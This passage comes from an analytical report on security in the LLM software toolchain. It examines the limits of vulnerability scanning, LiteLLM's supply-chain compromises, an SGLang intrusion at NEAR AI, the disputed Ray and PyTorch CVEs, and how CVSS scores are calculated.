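About 71% of the pairs involved flaws of high or critical severity. The share of affected services with such a flaw may differ, because a few neglected servers can contribute many pairs. The paper also reports that 35.5% of the 81,294 pairs that the researchers tied to important LLM resources threatened model files. Those pairs make up 21.6% of all 133,411.

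### When a version number misleads

Some software distributors backport fixes, meaning they fix a flaw in an old version without changing its main version number. Shodan warns that it can't detect such a fix from the version number alone.

A server's main version number can make its software look much more out of date than it is. West and Moore, in *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns*, examined 4.8 million Ubuntu servers that ran OpenSSH, a remote login program. The main version number suggested that 80% were more than three years out of date. But the patch number, which Ubuntu's servers also report, showed that about 80% had installed patches immediately. The servers still weren't fully secure, because 7 of the 27 flaws in the study never received a backport, which is a fix adapted for an older version.

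Backports are probably less common for products such as Ollama and Dify, which operators often install directly from the project. But a team that patches its own fork or container, as the Apertus team did, can create the same mismatch.

Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, compared Shodan's version-based matches with tests that send a harmless request to check for the flaw itself. For 20 flaws in general web software, the tests contradicted more than 95% of the matches. Shodan had used both methods for two flaws, and no server appeared in both sets of results.

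The true number of affected LLM services is probably well above the roughly 1,400 that would remain if 95% of the 28,870 reported were also false matches. Shodan infers thousands of different flaws from general server information, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote a separate version check for each product. Direct tests also miss real flaws. Huang and colleagues' tests found only 79% of the vulnerable servers among those the team had set up itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may flag safe services and miss vulnerable ones, but they don't estimate how often.

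A version match can also wrongly flag a server whose vulnerable feature is switched off. Huang and colleagues give the example of Bitbucket, a service for storing code, whose operators could temporarily protect it by disabling public repositories without changing the version number. This error could be common with inference engines because they have many optional features. For example, a version-based scan for CVE-2025-47277 would count every vLLM server with an affected release, including those that never used the vulnerable feature.

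A security advisory may be wrong about which versions a flaw affects. If it is wrong about a version, scans that rely on it can misclassify every server running that version. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) treats finding the affected versions as an open research problem and presents a benchmark of 1,128 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Some tools trace a flaw back to the code change that introduced it, while others search old releases for similar code.

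### Decoys and servers that disappear

Scanners can mistake other researchers' decoys for real systems. In September 2025, the scanning company Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, more than half of them on Amazon's network. Many of these looked suspicious because they offered so many services, which a real model server has little reason to do. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that over 70% of the Amazon hosts offered at least 49 different services, while no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, offered more than 26.

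Censys removed every host with more than 45 services as a likely decoy, which left about 10,600. It then sent two harmless prompts to each, and about 1,500 answered at least one. The cutoff is a rule of thumb and would miss a decoy that imitates a single product. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar filter, so their total may include decoys. A decoy set up to report an old version would count as vulnerable.

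Many real servers are online only briefly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the observations. This may help explain why only 8% of the Ollama services that Wang and colleagues found in FOFA's index still responded.

Other counts differ just as widely. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found 320,102 services from 15 products in FOFA, almost half of them Ollama. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a Shodan search that Cisco Talos, a security research group, had run seven months earlier, and found about 22 times as many Ollama servers. According to the article, better indexing by Shodan probably explains part of the increase.

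| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in FOFA | 155,423 |
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | Results in Shodan | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts on one day, before removing likely decoys | 21,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | The same hosts after removing likely decoys | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | All hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
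| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Results in Shodan | Over 25,000 |

The two counts from September 2025 that didn't filter out decoys differ by a factor of about 18, so comparing counts from different sources can't establish a trend. Repeating one method is better, but only if the index hasn't changed.

### Default keys and open sockets

Some dangerous settings can't be detected from a version number. The gateway LiteLLM uses a master key to control access, and its documentation includes an example key that some operators never change. A scan for known flaws would class an up-to-date gateway with this default key as safe. In February 2026, the cloud security company Wiz checked 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, 294 (9.6%) accepted the default key, including 191 that required no key. This is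 stronger evidence than a version match because Wiz observed each gateway accept the key.

Oligo Security looked for systems that might have the ShadowMQ flaw by searching the public internet for the recognisable bytes that ZeroMQ programs send at the start of each connection. It found thousands of open connections, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ. Oligo reports that some connections clearly belonged to inference servers but doesn't say how many. The opening bytes also don't show whether a program passes messages to pickle, so the search can't establish how many inference engines are vulnerable.

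### What attackers tried on decoy gateways

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and other AI services. Attackers exploited two flaws in LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside tools:

- CVE-2026-59822 was a faulty login check. When LiteLLM failed to validate a user's token, it granted access instead of refusing it.
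- CVE-2026-42271 was in a feature for testing a connection to a tool. LiteLLM ran the command in the tool's settings without checking it. Attackers used this to install software that mines cryptocurrency, then sent back a normal reply so that the test appeared to succeed.

The second flaw normally required a login. But Starlette, a web framework LiteLLM relies on, had a flaw (CVE-2026-48710) that could let a request bypass the login check in some configurations. With both flaws present, someone without a login could run code on the gateway. An analyst who looked only at LiteLLM might have assumed that only existing users could exploit its flaw, and a scan that checked only LiteLLM's version would not have shown whether Starlette was vulnerable. This is good evidence for the 2024 claim, because the severity of a flaw in one project depended on the version of another.

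The attackers also knew how LiteLLM worked. Some read the master key from the running program's memory, because it wasn't stored in a file. Others tried the default key and asked the model to identify itself. They could learn from the answer whose service they had reached and whether it was worth abusing.

Much of the other traffic was less sophisticated. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes a flaw that let a user with read-only access change a gateway's settings. But almost all the attackers on Zenity's decoys sent no key or a default one, and none used a read-only account. They seem to have been looking for gateways whose operators had never set up proper access control, which fits the view that neglect of basic security causes much of the harm.

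Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers tried to exploit another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, within days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026. Monthly updates would have been too slow for some operators.

Counts of attacks on decoys are hard to interpret. Zenity recorded nearly 10,000 attempts, while Techzine reports that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The companies used different units and decoys, and one automated tool can produce thousands of attempts. The figures show that attackers look for these systems, but not how often they succeed against real ones.

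### A compromised gateway, step by step

Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026), published in August, describes three compromised systems, including a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker entered through the exposed gateway, probably by combining the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. The attack then proceeded as follows:

1. The attacker read the gateway's environment settings and copied out the keys for model providers, the master key and the database login.
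2. The gateway downloaded and started a malicious program disguised as an ordinary system service.
3. The program examined the machine, removed other attackers' mining software and prepared to mine cryptocurrency.
4. The attacker used the stolen login to copy model settings and users' keys from the gateway's database.
5. Finally, the attacker added a login key of their own so that they could return.

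Updating LiteLLM at this point would have closed the original entry route, but the stolen provider keys would still have worked until the operator replaced them. The attacker could also have returned using the added login key. A scan after the update would have recorded the gateway as safe.

The second compromised system ran RAGFlow. The attacker changed its startup code to capture any provider keys that users entered later. Microsoft could not determine which flaw had allowed this. Several known flaws were plausible, but Microsoft's monitoring could not distinguish them because all the relevant code ran inside the same process. Even with records from the affected machine, analysts may be unable to match an attack to a CVE.

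In the third case, the attacker bypassed the login of Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. Kestra could control other containers on the same machine, which let the attacker read their settings, including any passwords stored there. The damage therefore depended on both the login flaw and the permissions the operator had given Kestra.

Microsoft and Wiz both saw attacks involving LiteLLM's MCP features, and CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. Microsoft and Wiz sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise these threats, but together these records are strong evidence that the attacks were real. Three cases are too few to establish how common such attacks are.

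### Systems that scans can't reach

Scans cover training and data preparation far less well than serving. Of the six products in Wang and colleagues' table, only TensorBoard is mainly a training tool, and its 317 reachable services make up 0.5% of the total. Hou and colleagues found 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which developers use to write and run code in a browser. Some probably prepare data or train models, but scanners can't distinguish them by fingerprint from notebooks for schoolwork or finance. None of the 15 products in that study was a distributed training framework such as DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM.

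Training clusters normally run on private networks, so these scans can't show whether the software inside them is up to date. The decoys that Wiz names also leave out training clusters; they imitate gateways, databases, model servers and tools for building applications.

Researchers can also learn little about large AI laboratories from the visible model servers. SentinelLABS found that 56% of the Ollama hosts it observed were on the kind of networks that supply home and office internet connections. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion weights, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. A large laboratory may run thousands of inference servers behind one public gateway, and an outside scanner would detect only the gateway. The laboratory could scan the rest from inside its own network, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

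## What incident reports show

After an attack, a company sometimes publishes an account of what happened inside its own network, which can cover systems that an internet scan can't reach, including build pipelines. A build pipeline automatically turns a project's source code into packages and publishes them. It is easy to leave out of a map of the LLM toolchain because it never handles a model or a user's request, but everyone who installs a component runs whatever that component's pipeline produced.

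In March and October 2026, attackers used LiteLLM's releases to reach the people who install it. In November, an attacker entered the servers of the hosting company NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang.

### March: a security scanner in the build pipeline

Trivy is a scanner from the company Aqua Security that developers run on their own software to find known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's pipeline installed it automatically. The attack took about five days:

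1. The attackers began with a credential that its owner had replaced but not fully revoked, according to SOCRadar, a security company.
2. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts, which exist for automated tasks, to publish a malicious version of the scanner. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* adds that the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub.
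3. LiteLLM's pipeline installed the malicious scanner, which stole a token for uploading packages to PyPI.
4. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, soon afterwards, 1.82.8.
5. Both versions searched the computers that ran them for passwords and access keys.

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. In version 1.82.8, it also ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

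A reviewer who read all of LiteLLM's source code would not have found the malicious code, because the attackers uploaded the compromised packages straight to PyPI, outside the normal release process. SOCRadar lists installations from the GitHub repository as unaffected. The pipeline's settings would have looked reasonable too, since they called a reputable security scanner that became dangerous without any change to the settings, though a cautious reviewer might have objected to installing new versions automatically. A software bill of materials (SBOM) for LiteLLM probably wouldn't have helped, because it lists the components of the finished package, and the scanner isn't one of them.

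The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) presents the first figure as fact in its headline, but the article includes CloudSEK's caveat that the figures are "reconstructed exposure" and need independent verification. They are estimates of who could have received the malicious code, and CloudSEK did not confirm that attackers stole anything from each organisation. It is also unclear whether the larger figure counts pipelines or pipeline files, because SOCRadar gives it as about 434,000 pipeline files, and one project can have several.

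People noticed the LiteLLM attack quickly because of a mistake in the malicious code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the code started a new Python process, which ran the code again and started another. A user whose computer ran out of memory traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* concludes that the industry "got lucky" and that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. That is speculation, but it is unclear who else would have reported the attack within 40 minutes.

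### October: a malicious official release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Its *Security Update* (2026) lists isolated environments, stronger security checks and a clearer separation between releases and other work. The company also hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway's code and started paying outsiders who reported flaws, but the new release process still published malware seven months later.

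*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), by LiteLLM engineer Mateo Wang, gives the company's final account. On 27 May, a configuration file in one of the company's public repositories exposed the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, so anyone who had copied the key could still use it.

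An attacker did so on 10 October, 136 days later. The agent system was an experiment, but it held a GitHub token from the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation that gave full control of every repository. The attacker used this token to run automated jobs that copied out more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, Zanki (2026) reported traces of these jobs from 11 days before the release, which fits Wang's date.

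The attacker next tried to make LiteLLM's release tool build from a malicious repository. The tool's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

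| Component | What the attacker used | What a separate review would probably have found |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository | The exposed master key | Current files that no longer contained the key |
| Agent system | The owner's GitHub token | A token with far too much access |
| LiteLLM's public source code | Nothing | Nothing wrong |
| Release tool | The owner's power to override rules | Strict rules, until the attacker removed them |
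| Approval step | Two engineers' tokens | Two valid approvals |
| Published package | Added malicious files | Files that didn't match the public source |

Unlike the March attack, this one passed through a component with an obvious fault. A review of the agent system alone should have found the owner's token, but a reviewer would first have had to think of including an experimental tool in a review of release security. No package depended on the tool, so the usual dependency map would have left it out. The connection was a token, which gave a minor internal project control over what thousands of other organisations installed.

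LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum. The container images were available for longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Customers who used the company's separate enterprise registry were not affected.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Martin writes that the attack probably hit "tens of thousands of users", but the number of downloads doesn't directly give the number of users. An automated build system can download a package many times, and a single download to a company's internal mirror can supply many machines. There is better evidence that the malware worked, because about four and a half hours after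 the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

LiteLLM also changed its explanation of the attack. It first believed the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet, and the Korean summary repeats this version. Later on 23 October, LiteLLM attributed the attack to the unrevoked key instead. An analyst who classified the incident from the first explanation would have recorded the wrong cause.

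### What the signature proved

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. A valid signature on a container image therefore shows that the image hasn't changed since signing and that the signer had access to the key. Both were true of the malicious release, but the signature couldn't show that the image came from LiteLLM's reviewed source code or that the engineers whose tokens approved the release knew about it.

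Signatures would have been more useful in March, when the attackers used a token to upload packages outside the normal release process. A user who required proof that a package came from LiteLLM's official pipeline could have rejected those versions. In October, the attacker controlled the pipeline, so the same proof would have been genuine.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to keyless signing in November. The pipeline now obtains a short-lived certificate that identifies the automated job doing the signing, so there is no long-term key for attackers to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for checking a December release, which name a particular job on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. In October, the attacker had changed that repository and then run the official release process, so keyless signing would probably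 have given version 1.107.0 a valid signature too.

Comparing the release with the source code would have worked better. Singh (2026) did this on the day of the attack in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The source archive on PyPI matched a recent version of the public code except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. The fifth added one line to the build settings that made the build tool include another folder. That folder was missing from the archive, but all seven ready-to-install packages contained its malicious files.

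An automatic comparison would have to ignore the four harmless edits but flag the fifth, and examine the finished packages as well as the source archive. The version label didn't help, because it pointed to different code whose settings listed the version as 1.108.0. Such comparisons are much easier when a project's releases normally match its source exactly.

### November: a flaw in SGLang at NEAR AI

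NEAR AI runs open models for customers and sells a confidential mode, which uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the company operating the machine shouldn't be able to read the data inside. The attack went through the inference engine running there:

SGLang → one inference server → NEAR AI's infrastructure → older internal systems

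NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) was published on 9 November, the day after the attacker had access to customers' requests. The attacker used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to run code on one server, then moved from there into other systems. NEAR AI lists the following effects:

- The attacker downloaded account details, such as names and email addresses, for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product.
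- The attacker retrieved chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the enclaves.
- Logs exposed the access keys of two cloud customers.
- On 8 November, the attacker could have read requests while the compromised server was processing them, including requests in confidential mode.

The company found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat product. It says the attacker could have read confidential requests, but doesn't claim that this happened.

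A review of the enclave alone would have found nothing wrong. The enclave protects data from the machine's operator and from other software on the machine, and nothing in NEAR AI's account suggests that this protection failed. But SGLang runs inside the enclave because it has to read requests to answer them, so an attacker who takes control of SGLang can read them too.

NEAR AI publishes the code and settings of its confidential system so that customers can verify what is running. This check can confirm that a server runs the published version of SGLang but, like LiteLLM's signature, it can't confirm that the version is safe.

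The report gives no CVE number and doesn't identify the faulty part of SGLang, so readers can't tell from it whether the flaw was related to the pickle flaws that other researchers found in SGLang earlier in the year. NEAR AI reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests that NEAR AI believed the maintainers didn't know about it. If they didn't, a scan for known vulnerabilities would have missed the flaw before the attack.

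This incident is weaker evidence against single-component reviews than the LiteLLM attacks are, because a review of SGLang alone could in principle have found the flaw. Other components determined how much damage the flaw caused. The attacker went from the inference server to older systems that held the account details and agent data, and an audit of SGLang wouldn't reveal those connections. The report appeared very soon after the attack, and some of its details may change, as details of the LiteLLM attacks did.

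### Flaws in code and stolen trust

The NEAR AI attack depended on a bug of the kind that the methods in earlier sections are meant to find, and maintainers can fix such a bug once it is found. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen credentials to publish software under a trusted name. PyPI accepted a valid token in March, and the release tool accepted two valid approvals in October. Fuzzing either system would probably not have exposed the problem, because both worked as their developers intended.

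In SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*, an executive at the security company Miggo similarly said that attackers in March had to wait for organisations to install a poisoned package, whereas attackers can target any unpatched gateway they can reach.

Official records don't always distinguish flaws in code from malicious releases. SOCRadar links the March attack to CVE-2026-33634, which CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 March. SC Media says the attackers exploited "a vulnerability" in Trivy, but BoostSecurity reports that they misused a service account. A CVE is a practical way to warn people about a malicious release. But researchers who count CVEs to measure code quality should exclude such entries, because better code in Trivy or LiteLLM would not have prevented the theft of a token.

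Analysts can still study a release process systematically, much as they study connections between programs. LiteLLM's release tool relied on the assumption that two tokens meant two people had agreed, but nothing guaranteed this once both tokens were stored where the owner's account could reach them. Assume-guarantee reasoning would have exposed the problem if the analysis had included tokens and approval rules.

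The two kinds of failure also call for conflicting advice about updates. Attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days, so operators should install fixes quickly. But operators who automatically installed the newest LiteLLM release on 21 October received malware, which those who had pinned an earlier version avoided. Waiting 24 hours before installing any release would have avoided both attacks, since PyPI and LiteLLM had removed the malicious versions by then. However, it would also have delayed every security fix by a day, and if everyone waited, fewer early users would be there to notice a problem.

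These attacks only partly support the 2024 claim. They show that a serious risk can pass through tools and credentials that a review of the final product would miss. But the October attack did not depend on any subtle interaction. Revoking one key, or giving the agent system a token with limited access, would have stopped it. On 8 September, while the exposed key still worked, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, which is an outside audit of a company's security controls. The audit may have covered an earlier period, so it is unclear whether the auditors could have caught the mistake. Neglect of basic security practice explains much of this case, and it did so much damage because many systems were connected.

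### Why these cases don't give a rate

These reports are not enough to calculate how often such attacks happen. LiteLLM had two malicious incidents in seven months, which is high for one project, but it may not be typical. It is an attractive target because its gateways hold keys for many model providers. It may also have had weaker controls than other projects, or published more about its failures.

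In May, attackers also published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official library for the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected by this attack because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through that library. The problem is therefore wider than one project, but these figures again include only the attacks that someone noticed.

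Victims further down the chain have reported even less. Martin wrote on 26 October that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to version 1.107.0, despite the 49,000 downloads and the stolen credentials already in use. Some affected organisations may not know they lost anything. Others may have replaced their keys and had no legal duty to announce it. Counting only confirmed victims would therefore give far too low an estimate of how many were affected, while counting downloads or exposed pipelines could give one that is far too high.

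The cases also concern gateways and serving, where users and outside researchers are more likely to notice problems. An attack that altered a training set could leave no crash or unexpected bill to investigate, so the lack of similar reports about data preparation or training is only weak evidence that attacks there are rare.

Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing a random sample of releases from many toolchain projects with their public source, as Singh did for LiteLLM. The sample would need to include releases that package sites have since removed, because both malicious LiteLLM uploads were removed within hours. This would show how often releases differ from their source, but it would miss malicious code added to the source itself. Intrusions like the one at NEAR AI would need a different method, since they leave the published software unchanged and only the operator has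 the records.

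## Disputes, severity scores and repairs

When someone reports a flaw, the project's developers decide whether they agree, how serious it is and how to fix it. Advisories, bug trackers and change histories record many of these decisions. These records also cover distributed training, which scans and incident reports reveal little about. Ray and PyTorch have both faced disputes over almost the same question.

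### Ray's missing login

Developers use Ray to train, tune and serve models on a cluster. Users send programs to the cluster through Ray's Jobs API, and Ray runs them. In late 2023, researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that the Jobs API required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster.

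In Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company called this "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Its argument was roughly as follows:

1. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send.
2. Anyone who can send a request to Ray's dashboard is already inside the security boundary and can simply ask Ray to run code.
3. A bug that lets the same person run code in some other way gives them no new power.
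4. Operators must therefore keep untrusted machines away from the cluster.

The conclusion follows if everyone who can reach the dashboard is trusted. Oligo Security doubted that this was true in practice. It found that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged operators to make the dashboard listen on every network interface, and that the industry experts it consulted had never heard of the Jobs API. Listening on every interface removes one of the barriers Anyscale was relying on, though it doesn't by itself put a server on the internet.

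Anyscale had decided against adding a login because it feared that users would trust the login and neglect network security. That concern is fair, since a password can be stolen, but without a login, a single firewall mistake leaves the cluster unprotected. The company accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as an extra layer.

### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting the lack of a login on real clusters, a campaign it named ShadowRay. The oldest sign of an intrusion dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before MITRE published the CVE, so the attackers evidently didn't learn of the weakness from the public record.

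The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the victims' GPUs. The compromised clusters also exposed database passwords, cloud keys and tokens for outside services. Some Hugging Face tokens let their holder overwrite existing models, so an intrusion into one cluster could have spread to everyone who downloaded those models, though Oligo doesn't report that this happened.

The size of the campaign is uncertain. Oligo's report refers to thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, while its researchers told TechTarget that they had observed about 500 exposed IP addresses. These figures could all be right, because one cluster can contain many machines behind one address. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in its catalogue of known attacks, relies on Oligo's account of the campaign, so it isn't independent confirmation.

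The dispute made the problem harder to notice. The CVE programme had tagged the entry as "disputed", which means the programme takes no position on who is right. According to Oligo, many scanners ignored disputed entries, and the OSV database didn't contain this one. An operator could therefore scan an exposed cluster and get a clean result.

Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are unexpectedly open. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) describes a simple check in which a script on the cluster contacts a server that Anyscale runs. This is more useful than a version check because it tests directly for open ports. However, an operator who doesn't know about the risk has little reason to run it.

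### Where Ray stands now

In March 2024, Anyscale said it would add authentication in Ray 2.11, which it expected to release that April. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last updated in December 2025, mentions token authentication only from version 2.52.0 and describes it as optional. The entry is still marked as disputed.

In November 2025, Oligo reported another campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the earlier attacks. The growth rate is unreliable because some of the servers were decoys and a caption in the same article calls the increase tenfold, which doesn't fit those totals. But strangers could clearly still reach many clusters two years after the disclosure. The attackers used Ray's normal scheduling features to spread to every machine in a cluster, so they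 needed no other flaw.

Scanners can now find the entry, but the databases disagree about it. MITRE's record names two affected versions, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. GitLab lists every version up to 2.49.2 and adds that no solution is available. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* now includes the flaw and marks it as disputed. None of these version lists fits the problem well, because even a new release is unsafe on an open network with tokens switched off, and proper network isolation may make an old one safe.

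The weakness category is also misleading. CISA filed the flaw under CWE-918, which covers tricking a server into contacting an address the attacker chooses. GitLab lists it under CWE-918 and one other category, but not under CWE-306 (missing authentication), which describes the complaint much better.

A different flaw has since weakened Anyscale's original argument. CVE-2025-62593 affected Ray before version 2.52.0 and let an attacker reach the dashboard through a developer's web browser. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* that Ray's defense against such requests relied on checking how the browser identified itself, which a browser can change. A developer could keep Ray on a private machine, as instructed, and still be attacked after opening a malicious web page, in which case the ability to reach the dashboard is poor evidence of trust.

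Attackers exploited this flaw. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it. Unlike the missing login, this flaw could be fixed by upgrading Ray.

### A PyTorch flaw that officially no longer exists

CVE-2024-5480, the 2024 agenda's example of remote code execution in PyTorch, had a very different outcome. The flaw involved unrestricted remote calls, and the bug bounty site huntr published the entry on 6 June 2024. SecurityWeek's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft* reported it as critical, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5480* records its original severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

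The entry lasted less than four months. On 1 October, Bonaccorso (2024), in *Bug#1072969*, closed the corresponding report in the Debian operating system as a "non-issue", citing PyTorch's security policy. Debian closed it because PyTorch had documented the behaviour, not because anyone had repaired it. On 2 October, huntr withdrew the CVE, and NVD's *CVE-2024-5480* now lists it as rejected. *CVE-2024-5480 python-torch* (Benatto, 2024) shows that Fedora, another operating system, closed its report as "not a bug" later that month.

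A nearly identical complaint about PyTorch's remote calls, CVE-2024-48063, remained on record. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* marks the PyTorch package as "vulnerable" in every listed release but describes the flaw as a non-issue that MITRE should probably reject. A program that reads only the status field will issue a warning that Debian's staff consider unnecessary.

Withdrawn entries can also remain in commercial tools. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a discussion on PyTorch's developer forum, a user had updated from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because a scanner reported a dangerous flaw in remote calls, but the warning persisted. Someone who tried to help could find only the rejected CVE. If that entry caused the warning, the update was unnecessary, because the original entry covered only versions before 2.2.2.

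### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

The Ray and PyTorch complaints are technically similar. In both, a service designed to run code accepts it from anyone who can connect, and the developers tell operators in the documentation to restrict access. Yet the Ray record has a severity score of 9.8, while the PyTorch record no longer counts as a vulnerability. vLLM's developers also tell operators to use a private network, but they have published advisories for flaws in communication between machines.

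| Project | Reported flaw | Whom the project expects to connect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | No login for jobs (CVE-2023-48022) | Users and machines allowed to run code | Disputed; optional tokens added later |
| Ray | Access through a browser (CVE-2025-62593) | The developer, not a web page | Fixed in 2.52.0 |
| PyTorch | Unrestricted remote calls (CVE-2024-5480) | Other machines in a training job | Rejected |
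| vLLM | Service exposed on the wrong network (CVE-2025-47277) | Machines on the private network | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
| vLLM | Unsafe messages in the old engine (CVE-2025-30165) | Machines serving the same model | Advisory published; old engine not repaired |

It is reasonable to treat vLLM's network flaw differently from PyTorch's case. An operator could give vLLM a private address and still end up with a public service, although the setting implied that outsiders would be kept out. Nothing in PyTorch implied such protection. But vLLM's other case is hard to reconcile with PyTorch's, because vLLM's CVE remained for code that its maintainers chose not to repair, whereas PyTorch's CVE was removed because the behaviour was documented.

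Projects need to set their own security boundaries. Otherwise every notebook, compiler and command line would qualify for a CVE number as a remote code execution flaw. But developers can also rule a serious risk out of scope by adding a warning that few operators read. ShadowRay is strong evidence that such a warning isn't sufficient protection, though it doesn't prove that the original design was wrong for a well-isolated cluster.

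An analyst who compares distributed training frameworks by CVE count is therefore partly comparing their security policies. To avoid that, the analyst could record each behaviour (for example, "runs code from any connected machine") separately from the decision about whether it is a vulnerability.

### One flaw, several severity scores

A public CVSS score usually describes a flaw without reference to any particular installation. The 9.8 for Ray's missing login comes from an assessment that CISA added to MITRE's record, with these components:

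- An attacker can connect over a network (attack vector AV = 0.85).
- The attack is simple (complexity AC = 0.77).
- It requires no account (privileges PR = 0.85) and no action by a victim (user interaction UI = 0.85).
- It can cause high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability (C = I = A = 0.56).

Version 3.1 of CVSS combines them with two formulas:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

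Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

For Ray, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. (A flaw whose effects cross into a separately controlled system uses a different version of the impact formula. CISA judged that this didn't apply to Ray, but the PyTorch record assumed it did, which is how a similar flaw scored 10.0.)

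CVSS also has an environmental score, which lets operators adjust the components for their own systems. They can multiply C, I and A by 0.5 if the data and service matter little, or by 1.5 if they matter a lot. The bracketed part of the impact formula cannot exceed 0.915. The table applies these adjustments to hypothetical installations of Ray.

| Setting | Changed assumptions | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
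|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | None | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| Laptop experiment that only local users can reach | Local access and an account needed; low importance | 1.83 | 4.02 | 5.9 |
| The same laptop, reached through its browser | Developer must open a web page; low importance | 2.84 | 4.02 | 6.9 |
| Shared cluster on a private network | Attacker must be on that network; high importance | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
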